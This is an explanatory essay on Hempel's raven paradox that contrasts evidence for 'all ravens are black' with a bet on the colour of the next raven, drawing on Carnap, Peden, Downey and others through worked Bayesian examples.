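# The raven paradox and betting on the colour of the next raven

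## The raven paradox and a bet on the next raven

The raven paradox is a puzzle in confirmation theory, the part of philosophy of science that studies when evidence supports a hypothesis. In the 1940s the German-born philosopher Carl Gustav Hempel showed that two seemingly harmless principles about evidence together imply that a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black. Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept that conclusion or give up one of the principles.

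Suppose two people come across the same white shoe. One is a naturalist who wants to know whether the universal hypothesis (H), that all ravens are black, is true. The other holds a ticket that pays out if the next raven she sees is black. She needs only the next-raven prediction, the claim that one further raven, about which she knows nothing else, is black. If H is true, her ticket wins. But it will very probably win even if H is false, as long as exceptions are rare. One albino raven on a distant island would make H false but hardly change her chances. Hempel's puzzle concerns the naturalist's question. The bettor's question overlaps with it, but she also has to consider how probable a black raven is and what the ticket costs.

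### From black ravens to white shoes

In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Hempel (1945) started from the French philosopher Jean Nicod's proposal that an F that is also G favours the law "all F are G", and an F that is not G counts against it. Hempel added that anything that is not an F is irrelevant to the law, and he tried the resulting rule on four kinds of object and two sentences.

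| Object | "All ravens are black" | "All non-black things are non-ravens" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | confirms | neutral |
| Non-black raven | disconfirms | disconfirms |
| Black non-raven | neutral | neutral |
| Non-black non-raven | neutral | confirms |

The two sentences have the same content, since each rules out non-black ravens and nothing else. Logicians call the step from one to the other contraposition. Yet under this rule a black raven confirms only one of them and a white shoe only the other, so the evidence for a hypothesis depends on how someone words it.

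Hempel thought this unacceptable, so he proposed that whatever confirms a claim also confirms every logically equivalent claim (the equivalence condition). His main argument was that scientists deduce predictions from hypotheses, and a valid deduction stays valid when a premise is replaced by an equivalent sentence. Without the condition, whether a scientist could properly base a prediction on a hypothesis would depend on how the hypothesis was worded.

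He kept the part of Nicod's idea that seemed safest, which philosophers now call the Nicod condition: anything that is both F and G confirms "all F are G". In *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, Fitelson and Hawthorne derive the paradox from the two conditions in three steps, given here for a white shoe.

1. The shoe is non-black and a non-raven. By the Nicod condition, with "non-black" for F and "non-raven" for G, it confirms "all non-black things are non-ravens".
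2. By contraposition, "all non-black things are non-ravens" is equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. By the equivalence condition, the shoe confirms "all ravens are black".

Hempel's own examples were a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow. He saw that the problem gets worse, because H is also equivalent to "anything that is or is not a raven is either not a raven or black". Everything is or is not a raven, so by the same reasoning every non-raven confirms H, and so does every black thing. A black shoe therefore confirms H just as a white one does. The philosopher Nelson Goodman joked about the prospects this opens for "indoor ornithology", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) repeats.

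Sprenger (2008), in *Hempel and the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, presents the puzzle as three individually plausible claims that cannot all be true: the Nicod condition, the equivalence condition, and the intuition that a non-black non-raven does not confirm H.

### The early history

Accounts differ on when the paradox was first published. Hempel wrote in 1967 that he had stated the paradoxes briefly in a 1937 article. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, reads that article as at most foreshadowing the puzzle. By his account, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published it in 1940, crediting Hempel but giving no reference, and Hempel's own first printed formulation followed in 1943. Hempel published his full treatment in 1945. In it he recalled that his 1937 article and their conversations had drawn Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's attention to the paradoxes, and he described her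 article as the only published attempt at a solution that he knew of.

In *On confirmation*, Hosiasson-Lindenbaum (1940) used the hypothesis that every kitchen salt is soluble in water, where Hempel used ravens. She gave hypotheses degrees of confirmation between 0 and 1, governed by axioms like those of probability. As Hempel reports her suggestion in terms of ravens, a non-black non-raven confirms H, but less than a black raven does, because ravens are much less numerous than non-black things.

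Hempel found this interesting but had a reservation about the assumption that non-black things outnumber ravens. If we describe the world in terms of regions of space-time instead of ordinary objects, infinitely many regions contain a raven and infinitely many contain something non-black, and neither class is larger than the other. He allowed that the assumption may well hold for ordinary objects, though it could be hard to check for other hypotheses of the same form.

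Hosiasson-Lindenbaum also noticed that one more pinch of salt dissolving raises the degree of confirmation by only a minute amount, because people are already so confident that salt dissolves. This matters to anyone who already feels sure about ravens. For a fairer test of intuition, she suggested thinking about boron chloride in diethylene glycol, which probably nobody had yet examined.

### Confirmation as a rise in probability

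In Hempel's theory of confirmation, evidence confirms a hypothesis, disconfirms it or is neutral, and there are no degrees of confirmation. Most later work on the paradox uses probabilities, understood as degrees of belief that a reasonable person might hold. The prior is the probability of a claim before an observation is taken into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. An observation confirms a claim if the posterior is higher than the prior.

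To get from one to the other one needs to know how well the claim predicted the observation. Write P(E | H) for the probability of observation E if H is true. Bayes's theorem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* derives from the definition of conditional probability, is then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

A handier version of Bayes' theorem uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not-H). E confirms H if the ratio is above 1, disconfirms it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

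Suppose the naturalist gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that all ravens are black (H) and that 80 per cent of them are. She then picks one raven at random from a very large population, and it is black. This was certain if H is true and had a probability of 0.8 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Her odds on H rise from 1 to 1.25, and its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. If the raven had been white, the likelihood ratio and the probability of H would both have been zero.

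So the black raven confirmed H, but H is still only slightly more likely to be true than false. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes overall support for a hypothesis, which is its probability given all the evidence, from incremental support, or confirmation, which is an increase in that probability. The raven paradox is about incremental support, but a bettor has to act on the probability itself.

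### What a bet adds

The bettor can use the naturalist's numbers. Before anyone looks at a raven, the probability that all ravens are black is 0.5, and so is the probability that 80 per cent are. Her probability that the next raven will be black is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. She can be fairly confident that the next raven will be black while she is entirely undecided about H.

Whether to buy the ticket depends on its expected value, which is the sum of the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. Say the ticket costs $8 and pays $10 if the next raven is black. She gains $2 with probability 0.9 and loses $8 with probability 0.1:

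0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $8 = $1.

Over many such bets she would gain an average of about a dollar per bet, so she should buy the ticket if she cares only about average winnings. Suppose she then learns about the black raven that the naturalist picked. Her probability that the next raven is black rises from 0.90 to about 0.91, and the expected value of the ticket rises from $1.00 to about $1.11. The evidence is good, but it doesn't change her decision to buy.

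### What philosophers have made of the paradox

Hempel accepted that the white shoe confirms H and called the air of paradox a "psychological illusion". He blamed part of it on the idea that H is only about ravens. People may be interested in H because of ravens, but H restricts every object, since if it is true, nothing is both a raven and non-black. Chemists apply such hypotheses outside their apparent subject. Given that all sodium salts burn yellow, a chemist who holds an unknown substance in a flame and sees no yellow concludes that it contains no sodium salt.

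The other part of the illusion comes from knowledge that people use without noticing. Hempel credited Goodman with the basic idea. Suppose somebody holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. This looks ridiculous as support for the claim that sodium salts burn yellow, because everyone knew beforehand that ice contains no sodium salt, so no result could have counted against the claim. But if the experimenter does not know what the substance is, sees no yellow, and only afterwards finds that it contains no sodium salt, the hypothesis has passed a test it could have failed. Sprenger applies the point to birds. A grey bird that looks very like a raven threatens H until a genetic analysis shows that it is closer to a crow.

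I find it hard to see how a shoe in plain view could be like the grey bird, and Hempel's reply does not require it to be.

 A shoe that everyone can already see is a shoe resembles the piece of ice.

Fitelson and Hawthorne think Hempel had a good point here, but they point out that his formal theory cannot accommodate it. In that theory, evidence that confirms a hypothesis by itself still confirms it whatever background knowledge one adds. If the shoe confirms H for someone who knew nothing about the object, it must also confirm H for someone who already knew that it was not a raven, which is the verdict Hempel wanted to avoid. A probabilistic account can distinguish the two cases. The shoe confirms H for the first person if P(H | non-black and non-raven) is higher than P(H), and for the second if it is higher than P(H | non-raven), so the answer may well differ between them.

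Hempel and Goodman had another argument for their conclusion. If all one knows is that some object is not a raven, that supports the claim that nothing is a raven, and so the weaker claim that nothing non-black is a raven. The argument depends on the assumption that evidence for a claim is always evidence for whatever follows from it. Fitelson and Hawthorne note that, as Rudolf Carnap showed in 1950, this assumption fails if confirmation means a rise in probability. This matters for the bettor too, because evidence for H may not be evidence that the next raven is black, even though that follows from H.

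The philosopher John Watkins objected in 1957 that Hempel had made confirmation too easy, since anyone could gather plenty of support for H without going out to look at ravens. Watkins wanted hypotheses to be judged by whether they survive severe tests. Sprenger reports a good reply by H. G. Alexander, who argued that surviving past tests matters only if it gives some reason to expect success in future ones, and that this is inductive reasoning again. Sprenger himself thinks that a white shoe is a genuine test of H when someone samples at random from all objects, with no idea where ravens are to be found, though few people look at their shoes that way.

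Defenders of what Vranas calls the standard Bayesian solution also accept the conclusion. They add, much as Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had, that the support is tiny because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens.

W. V. Quine rejected the conclusion. As Fitelson and Hawthorne explain, his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" restricted the Nicod condition to natural kinds, groups whose members are similar enough for one to be a guide to the others. Ravens form such a group, but non-ravens, which include shoes and galaxies, do not, so the derivation fails at its first step. It is hard to say which groups qualify, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach has not contributed much to this debate.

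A few writers attack the logic instead. Sisti (2024), in *Ravens and Strawberries*, blames the equivalence condition for the discomfort and prefers to formalise laws with a kind of "if" that does not allow contraposition. She imagines ravens that have never eaten a strawberry. All the non-poisonous things they have eaten were non-strawberries, so they conclude by contraposition that all strawberries are poisonous, when they ought to try one instead.

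Peden (2020), in *A conciliatory answer to the paradox of the ravens*, argues that when people hear that evidence confirms "all ravens are black", they ordinarily take this to mean, in part, that the evidence makes it more reliable to predict that a given raven will be black. He uses the term predictive confirmation for evidence that does this as well as supporting H, and distinguishes it from confirmation in the plain sense. Given this distinction, Peden concludes, no sense of "confirms" makes the claims behind the paradox both plausible and inconsistent. The naturalist could then accept the shoe as evidence for H, and the bettor could still see no reason in it to pay more for her ticket.

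## Decide whether the question is about all ravens or the next one

Peden took part of this idea from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to make inductive logic as exact as deductive logic. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap (1945) imagined an engineer who trusts the physical laws behind the design of a bridge because they are very reliable. Carnap thought the engineer would bet that this bridge will not be an exception to those laws, or that none of the bridges he builds in his lifetime will be. He did not think the engineer's trust meant he would bet that the laws hold everywhere and always.

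Carnap made the same point about a Mr X, who has seen many swans, all of them white. Mr X is willing to bet that the next swan he sees will be white. He may never have wondered whether every swan in the universe is white, and if he had, he would not bet on it.

On the usual account, Mr X first infers that all swans are white and then deduces that the next one will be. Carnap thought the first step unnecessary, because Mr X can infer the colour of the next swan directly from the swans he has seen. The law would also be a poor basis for the prediction, because in Carnap's system it has a very low probability, or zero if there are infinitely many things. Carnap still thought it useful to print universal laws in textbooks, as handy tools for finding such predictions.

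### Carnap's measure of reliability

Carnap proposed two ways to measure how reliable a law is by the probability of its instances. The *instance confirmation* of "all ravens are black" is the probability that the next object, whatever it is, will not be a non-black raven. The *qualified-instance confirmation* is the probability that the next raven will be black. "Qualified" means that the object already counts as a raven.

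The ticket holder needs the qualified-instance confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap treated the probability of a claim, given all the relevant evidence, as a fair rate for betting on it. A qualified-instance confirmation of 0.99 would therefore make $9.90 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the next raven is black.

To see how the two measures differ, take a language with only two properties, being a raven and being black. There are then four kinds of object, and Carnap's preferred rule gives each kind a probability of one quarter before anyone has looked at anything. After some observations, the probability that the next object is of a given kind is the number of that kind seen so far plus one, divided by the total number of objects seen plus four. It follows that, after b black ravens and w non-black ones,

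P(next raven is black) = (b + 1) / (b + w + 2).

Suppose someone has seen 98 black ravens and nothing else. The qualified-instance confirmation is 99/100, and the instance confirmation is 1 − 1/102, also about 0.99. If she then sees 900 white shoes, the instance confirmation rises to 1 − 1/1002, or about 0.999, because most objects now seem to be shoes, and a shoe cannot be a counterexample to the law. The qualified-instance confirmation stays at 0.99 because its formula does not include the number of shoes. So the shoes make it safer to bet that the next thing she meets will not be a white raven, but no safer to bet that the next raven will be black. This result depends on Carnap's rule, under which the colours of other things have no bearing on the colours of ravens, so somebody with different background beliefs could get a different answer.

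The wording of the law matters too, because Carnap defined qualified-instance confirmation for a pair of properties rather than for the law alone. If the law is worded "all non-black things are non-ravens", we need the probability that the next non-black thing will not be a raven. After the 98 black ravens this is only 1/2, because she has not yet seen anything non-black. After the 900 shoes it is 901/902.

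### What the engineer needs

Carnap seems right that no engineer building a bridge needs a law to hold throughout space and time. But "the next case" can mean one case or very many. Carnap moved within one sentence from a single bridge to all the bridges that engineers will build in the next thousand years. He then defined his measures for one instance and remarked that it would be easy to judge a hundred in the same way.

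The probability that the next ravens will all be black depends heavily on how many are meant. After 98 ravens, all black, Carnap's rule gives a probability of 0.99 that the next one is black, about 0.50 that the next hundred all are, and about 0.09 that the next thousand all are. Even a single bridge may involve many cases, since Carnap wrote the engineer's law as a claim about every point of space and time, and a bridge has thousands of bolts. Whether one bolt holds is probably much more closely tied to whether the others do than one raven's colour is to another's, so the engineer can be more confident than these figures suggest. Still, someone who says she cares only about the next few cases should say how many.

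She should also say which ones. Carnap describes three physicists who each heat a hundred pieces of metal to test whether all metals expand. One uses only iron, another uses iron and copper, and the third uses six different metals. Carnap thought the physicist with six metals had the best reasons both to call the law well founded and to expect future pieces to obey it. That is sensible if the next piece could be any metal, but somebody who knows it will be iron would probably prefer the hundred results for iron. Similarly, a bettor who will spend the day in one forest would rather hear about the ravens there than about a few from each continent.

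### Gower's objection

Suppose the person who saw 98 black ravens now sees a white one. H is false, and nothing she sees later can change that. Her qualified-instance confirmation falls only from 0.99 to 99/101, or about 0.98. If she then sees another 900 black ravens, it rises to 999/1001, or about 0.998, which is higher than before she saw the white raven.

Gower objected in *Scientific Method* (1997) that on Carnap's proposal, a law everyone knows to be false can be highly reliable. He didn't find this very surprising, since people still rely on classical mechanics. But he was troubled that Carnap's measure gives people no grounds for believing, as they do, that some reliable laws are true and others false. For example, the law that an object's mass does not depend on its velocity is fine for most purposes but breaks down near the speed of light. Gower said that Newton's inverse-square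 law of gravity has passed its tests, and that we think we can rely on it in any context.

The gravity example is a poor choice, because Newton's law is also slightly wrong, for instance in predicting Mercury's orbit. But Gower's point does not depend on the example. Anyone who wants to say that one law is true and another merely useful has to assign a probability to the law itself.

This is a serious problem for the naturalist, who cannot call H well confirmed with a white raven in front of her. It is no problem for the bettor, since 0.998 is the right probability for her to use on Carnap's rule. Peden suggests that Carnap could have answered Gower by saying that he only meant to measure how good a law is as a rule of thumb.

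### Peden's two conditions

Peden himself wanted to explain what people mean when they call something evidence that all ravens are black. Nobody would say that about a black raven if they had just seen a white one. So he kept Carnap's idea as half of a definition and added a condition about the law. In the version for probabilities, evidence E predictively confirms "all ravens are black", given what one already knows, if both of these hold:

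1. E raises the probability that all ravens are black.
2. E raises the probability that an otherwise unknown individual is black, on the assumption that it is a raven.

In symbols, with B for the background knowledge and a for the unknown individual, the conditions are

P(H | E and B) > P(H | B), and

P(a is black | E, B and a is a raven) > P(a is black | B and a is a raven).

The condition about the law handles Gower's case because, once a white raven has turned up, the probability of H is zero and no further evidence can raise it. To apply the condition about the individual, we assume that a is a raven and ask whether E makes it more likely to be black. We don't need any reason to think that a really is a raven. A bet works the same way if the bettor gets her money back when no raven appears.

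Carnap's measure is a probability, while Peden's definition is about whether probabilities go up. The bettor can use both, but she can ignore the condition about the law, which is for people who want to know whether H is true.

Peden shows that one of the two conditions can hold without the other, using an example he credits to an anonymous referee. Two friends are betting on ten tosses of a coin that they know to be fair, and the first five tosses land heads. The probability that all ten land heads has risen from 1/1024 to 1/32, because only five more heads are needed. A ticket on ten heads is therefore worth thirty-two times as much as before. But the probability that the sixth toss lands heads is still 1/2, so the five heads confirm "all ten tosses land heads" without predictively confirming it.

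The generalisation became more probable only because half of the tosses it covers had already landed heads. This is why the individual in Peden's definition has to be one that the evidence does not cover. If it were picked at random from all ten tosses, the probability that it landed heads would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, although nobody had learned anything about the tosses still to come.

On an island with twenty ravens, each black one that a naturalist ticks off leaves one fewer that could be an exception. This supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black (H), even if the colour of one raven is no guide to the colour of the next.

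### Why the equivalence condition fails

"All ravens are black" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "all non-black things are non-ravens", so their probabilities always rise together. But the predictions that go with them are different. In the first, we assume that something is a raven and predict that it is black, while in the second, we assume that something is not black and predict that it is not a raven.

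In a world of 990 black ravens, 10 white ravens and one white shoe, a prediction that a raven will be black is right 99 times out of 100, but a prediction that a non-black thing will not be a raven is right only once in 11 times. Evidence can make one of these predictions safer without helping the other. So the equivalence condition fails for predictive confirmation, and the argument from the white shoe to "all ravens are black" fails at its last step.

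Peden compares the difference between the two wordings to the difference between "and" and "but". "She was tired but cheerful" is true whenever "she was tired and cheerful" is true, but only the first suggests a contrast. He thinks the two wordings about ravens similarly suggest different predictions.

Evidence about things other than ravens can still predictively confirm the raven hypothesis. Peden imagines a traveller in the Amazon who barely understands the local language and cannot tell whether people are describing a white raven or a grey parrot. Learning that the bird was a parrot may well make it more probable that H is true and that some other raven is black.

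### Peden's lottery balls

Peden also gives a numerical example, but it contains mistakes. A machine draws two balls behind a screen. Each ball is either small or not, and either green or not, so there are sixteen possible combinations for the pair. The hypothesis is that all small balls are green. The observer then sees one ball, which is neither small nor green and so corresponds to the white shoe.

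Peden gives a probability of 15/32 to the combination in which both balls are small and green, and 1/32 to each of the other fifteen. These add up to 30/32 rather than 1. The published table also lists one combination twice and leaves another out. Peden then uses 0.5625 as the probability that the unseen ball is green if it is small, but in his table this is the probability that it is both small and green. He makes the same mistake with 0.125, which is the probability that the ball is neither small nor green.

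The obvious repair, adding the missing combination and scaling everything up so that the total is 1, spoils the example. The observed ball then makes the hypothesis slightly less probable and does not change the prediction that goes with the contrapositive.

A different repair that works is to assign the missing 2/32 to the combination in which the observed ball is small and green and the other ball is small but not green. The table gives each probability before and after the observer sees the ball that is neither small nor green.

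| Probability | As Peden gives it | Scaled up to 1 | Missing 2/32 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small balls are green | 0.719 → 0.750 | 0.767 → 0.750 | 0.719 → 0.750 |
| Unseen ball is green, if it is small | 0.563 → 0.500 | 0.818 → 0.500 | 0.750 → 0.500 |
| Unseen ball is not small, if it is not green | 0.125 → 0.500 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0.400 → 0.500 |

With the missing 2/32 restored, all of Peden's conclusions hold. The observed ball makes the hypothesis more probable, but it makes a small ball less likely to be green. It also makes a non-green ball more likely not to be small. So it predictively confirms "all non-green balls are not small" but not "all small balls are green". As expected, a small green ball, which corresponds to a black raven, raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.85 and the probability that the other ball is green, if it is small, to about 0.83.

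### Is the distinction redundant or ad hoc?

Someone might object that there is no need to keep a separate record of how safe the predictions are, because anyone who is confident that all ravens are black is already confident that there are no white ones.

Peden answers that people can be confident of a generalisation for reasons that make it useless for prediction. For example, it was almost certain that nobody would sleep unprotected in 2019 on the Elephant's Foot, an extremely radioactive lump of melted material from the Chernobyl disaster. It was therefore almost certain that everyone who did so would live for another ten years, because nobody would do it. But this was no reason to think that sleeping there was safe. Since people tend to forget why they believe things, Peden thinks it is good "epistemic hygiene" to keep track of which generalisations support predictions.

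His other answer is that a generalisation can still be useful after it turns out to be false. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a good rule of thumb even though a few do. "All presidents of the United States are men" will not be a good rule of thumb once there is an exception. Someone who has kept track of each rule's predictions will know which rules to keep.

Peden concedes that perfectly rational agents might not need these precautions. I think he concedes too much, at least where bets are concerned.

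Before buying a ticket, even an agent with a perfect memory has to work out the probability that the next raven is black, which differs from the probability of H.

He takes more seriously the worry that his solution is ad hoc. It is a claim about what people ordinarily mean, and he supports it with observations about language already familiar from the paradox. He suggests testing it by first checking that people accept contraposition, and then giving them the hypothesis in a form that suggests no prediction, such as "everything is a non-raven or black or both". If he is right, they should no longer mind that a white shoe is evidence for it. He also expects most people who are troubled by the shoe as evidence for "all ravens are black" to accept it as evidence for "all non-black things are non-ravens". He thinks considerable scepticism is reasonable until somebody tests these predictions.

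The bettor does not have to wait for the results. The experiments would show whether Peden is right about what people mean by "evidence", but the probability of H and the probability that the next raven is black can change separately either way.

### A white shoe in two small worlds

A made-up example shows how this can happen with an actual white shoe. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely. World A contains one raven and one shoe, while World B contains ten ravens and one shoe. In both worlds, a separate toss of a fair coin decides whether each object is black or white.

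In world A, all ravens are black if one coin lands the right way, which has a probability of 1/2. In world B, ten coins have to land the right way, which has a probability of 1/1024. The probability of H is the average of the two, about 0.250.

Somebody now picks an object at random, and it is a white shoe. In world A the probability of this was 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, since half the objects are shoes and a shoe has an even chance of being white. In world B it was 1/11 × 1/2 = 1/22. The observation was therefore 5.5 times as probable in world A as in world B, and the probability of world A rises from 0.5 to 5.5/6.5, or about 0.846. The new probability of H is

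0.846 × 1/2 + 0.154 × 1/1024 ≈ 0.423.

So the white shoe is quite strong evidence that all ravens are black, and the naturalist should become much more confident of H. The shoe is evidence that there are few ravens, and the fewer there are, the better the chance that none of them is an exception. But it is no evidence about the colour of any particular raven. Whichever world this is, the next raven has an even chance of being black, so the probability is exactly 0.5 both before and after the shoe is seen, and the bettor should not pay any more for her ticket.

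If we change the example so that each raven in world B has a 60 per cent chance of being black, and leave everything else as it was, she should pay less after seeing the white shoe. The shoe still raises the probability of world A to 0.846 and the probability of H from about 0.253 to about 0.424. But ravens are less likely to be black in world A than in world B, so the probability that the next raven is black falls from 0.55 to about 0.515.

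Peden describes this kind of case in words, but he labels it inconsistently. By his definition, evidence counts predictively against a generalisation if it lowers the probability of either the generalisation or the prediction, so the shoe would count against H. In a footnote he denies this, because such evidence does not make the generalisation itself less probable. The label doesn't affect the bettor's decision. If her ticket costs $5.30 and pays $10, it was worth buying before she heard about the shoe but is not worth buying now.

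## Find out how the observed object was selected

The white shoe in the two small worlds was evidence about ravens because somebody picked it at random from all the objects there, and so might have picked a raven. If she had picked it from only the shoes, it would have taught her nothing about ravens, because each world has one shoe, which has an even chance of being white. Anyone who hears about a white shoe or a black raven therefore needs to know how the observer selected it.

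In *The Raven Paradox*, Allen Downey (2025) thinks Hempel's conclusion seems absurd because people are confused about sampling procedures. When people hear that somebody observed a red apple, they imagine she came across it by chance. Downey thinks the apple is evidence about ravens only if she deliberately chose a non-black thing and then checked whether it was a raven.

### Nine ravens and nineteen other things

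Downey's example is a world with 9 ravens and 19 other things. Nobody knows how many of the ravens are black (call this number i) or how many of the other things are (call it j). He gives every combination of i and j the same probability (a uniform prior). The ten possible values of i, from 0 to 9, are therefore equally likely, so the probability of H starts at 10 per cent.

Suppose somebody draws an object at random from all 28 and gets a black raven. This had probability i/28, so the observation supports each possible value of i in proportion to its size. The numbers from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the probability of H becomes 9/45, or 20 per cent.

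If she draws from the ravens instead, the probability of getting a black one is i/9. This is larger than i/28 but still proportional to i, and only the proportions matter in Bayes's theorem, so the probability of H again rises to 20 per cent.

Now suppose she draws from all 28 things and gets a non-black non-raven, such as a red apple. The probability of this was (19 − j)/28, which does not depend on i. She learns only about the colours of the non-ravens, so the probability of H stays at 10 per cent.

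Finally, she draws from the non-black things and gets a non-raven. The probability of this was

(19 − j) / [(9 − i) + (19 − j)],

where the bottom line counts all the non-black things, including any non-black ravens. Say ten of the other things are non-black. If all the ravens are black, she is certain to get a non-raven. If five of the ravens are non-black, the probability is 10/15, and if none of the ravens is black it is 10/19. Getting a non-raven therefore favours the larger values of i, and Downey finds that H rises to about 15 per cent.

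He does not work out what any of this means for a bet on the next raven, but the answer follows from his model. Before anyone looks at anything, the average share of ravens that are black is 0.5. After a black raven, it is

(1² + 2² + … + 9²) / (9 × 45) = 285/405 = 19/27,

or about 0.70. This is the right probability if the next raven comes from all nine, so that the same bird may turn up again. If it has to be one of the other eight, the probability is 2/3. After a non-raven from among the non-black things, the next raven is black with a probability of about 0.57.

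The table adds three procedures that Downey does not calculate.

| Drawn from | Result | H | Next raven, from all nine | Next raven, not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing drawn yet | – | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All things | black raven | 20% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ravens | black | 20% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Black things | raven | 15% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Black ravens | black raven | 11% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
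| All things | non-black non-raven | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Non-ravens | non-black | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Non-black things | non-raven | 15% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Someone who draws only from the black ravens learns only that there is at least one. This rules out i = 0 and leaves the other nine values equally probable, so the probability of H rises from 1/10 to 1/9. The draw leaves one fewer possible exception to H, as on the island with twenty ravens, but it gives no information about the colour of the other eight ravens, so someone betting on one of them gains nothing.

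Drawing from the black things is more disputed. Hempel and several later writers thought that a raven found this way could not support H, because nobody who looks only at black things could find a counterexample. Rinard disagrees in *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens*. If all ravens are black, there are probably more black ravens than one had thought, while the number of black mushrooms stays the same, so a black thing is more likely to be a raven. Downey's model supports her conclusion. An observation can therefore support H even if no result of the procedure could have refuted it.

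### Seeing the colour first

It may still seem odd that the same red apple is evidence for H when it is drawn from the non-black things but not when it is drawn from all things. The difference is easier to understand if the observer learns about the apple in two steps. A commenter on the online post *Black ravens and red herrings* describes a box containing one object, with a hole so small that only the object's colour is visible. Seeing that the colour is not black probably counts against H, since the object might be a non-black raven. Then somebody opens the box and finds that the object is not a raven, which cancels the evidence against H.

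In Downey's world, an average of 14 of the 28 things are non-black. If H is true, the average is only 9.5, because none of the ravens is non-black. Finding that a randomly chosen object is non-black therefore lowers the probability of H from 10 per cent to 10 × 9.5/14, or about 6.8 per cent. Finding that it is also not a raven raises the probability back to exactly 10 per cent. The probability that the next raven is black falls from 0.50 to about 0.43 and then returns to 0.50.

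If an observer set out to find a non-black thing, its colour provides almost no evidence against H, because she chose the colour. She learns only that something non-black exists, which lowers the probability of H to about 9.5 per cent. Finding that the thing is not a raven still counts fully in favour of H.

People often use this second kind of check. A commenter on another post, *Raven Paradox Revisited*, imagines a bartender who wants to know whether all the underage customers are drinking soft drinks. He can check the drinks of customers he knows are underage, or ask everyone with an alcoholic drink for proof of age. Nobody finds it strange that an adult with a beer counts as evidence if the bartender noticed the beer first. The commenter thinks the raven case seems different because there are so many non-black things and nobody sorts objects by colour.

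### Roulette wheels and red pencils

The usual Bayesian reply to the paradox is that a white shoe supports H, but by too little to notice. Downey doubts that this explains why the conclusion seems so wrong, and he offers an example with far fewer objects. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 1 to 36 are red or black and 0 and 00 are green. A factory inspector has to check that the zeros are green. Telling him that a red 19 is evidence for this sounds just as silly, even though there are so few pockets.

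Downey says that the evidence in this case would not be negligible, but it is still quite weak. Suppose the inspector knows that the other 36 pockets are not green, and thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the zeros are green. If he picks a pocket at random from the non-green ones and it is the red 19, the probability that both zeros are green rises from 33.3 to 34.2 per cent. If he picks one of the zeros and it is green, the probability rises to 67 per cent. So the number of other pockets matters a good deal even here, and a defender of the usual reply could say that people treat a small effect as no effect. That defence doesn't apply if he picks a pocket at random from the whole wheel and it is the red 19, because he then learns nothing about the zeros and people are right to call the pocket irrelevant.

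Downey also shows how fast the effect shrinks as the number of other things grows and the number of ravens stays at nine. Drawing a non-raven from the non-black things raises the probability of H from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent when there are 50 other things, to 11.5 per cent when there are 100, and to 10.2 per cent when there are 1,000. With 1,000, the probability that the next raven is black rises only from 0.500 to about 0.504, which adds four cents to the fair price of a ticket that pays $10 if it is black. Drawing a black raven from the ravens raises the probability of H to 20 per cent, however many other things there are.

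The statistician Richard Royall had made the main point in an appendix to his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence*, as Downey acknowledges. Royall compared H with the hypothesis that only a certain fraction of ravens are black. If someone picks a pencil at random and it is red, this is no evidence for either hypothesis, but if she picks a red object at random and it is a pencil, this is evidence for H. In the first case she picks only from pencils, whereas Downey picks his apple from all things, and the two procedures are not always equivalent.

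Downey thinks Royall's analysis has had little effect on the philosophical debate. But Rinard names Royall, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Horwich among those who give a large role to a version of the Nicod condition that applies only to objects drawn from the Fs. That version also yields a conclusion about white shoes, but only those drawn from the non-black things.

### What Hempel wanted to say

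Hempel's example of the ice relies on a distinction similar to the one between drawing a pencil from the pencils and drawing one from all objects. Fitelson and Hawthorne contrast two claims. The first is Hempel's paradoxical conclusion that learning that an object is a non-black non-raven confirms H. The second is a conditional version, that if we already know an object is not a raven, learning that it is non-black confirms H. Hempel accepted the first but not the second.

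His formal theory commits him to both because it defines confirmation in terms of logical entailment. In deductive logic, saying that X entails Y given Z is equivalent to saying that X and Z together entail Y. A theory built on entailment therefore cannot distinguish "non-black" as evidence given "non-raven" from "non-black and non-raven" as evidence on its own. The hypothetico-deductive account, on which observations confirm a hypothesis if they follow from it, has the same problem.

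Fitelson and Hawthorne suspect that Hempel missed the problem because he sometimes wrote as if objects confirm hypotheses and sometimes as if statements do. An observer who already knows that an object is a shoe learns something different by looking at it than an observer who doesn't, even though the object is the same.

Probabilities can express what Hempel wanted. Fitelson and Hawthorne report that the philosopher Patrick Maher proved in 1999, for a suitable class of probabilities of Carnap's kind, that

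P(H | non-black and non-raven) = P(H | non-raven).

So, as Hempel thought, the colour of an object already known not to be a raven is no evidence about ravens. In the two small worlds, too, learning that the object was a shoe raised the probability of H from 0.250 to 0.423, and learning that it was white added nothing. *Raven Paradox Revisited* makes a similar point about a white laptop. The laptop's colour may be independent of the colours of ravens, but if the object could have been a raven, seeing that it is a laptop can still affect how many ravens of each colour one expects.

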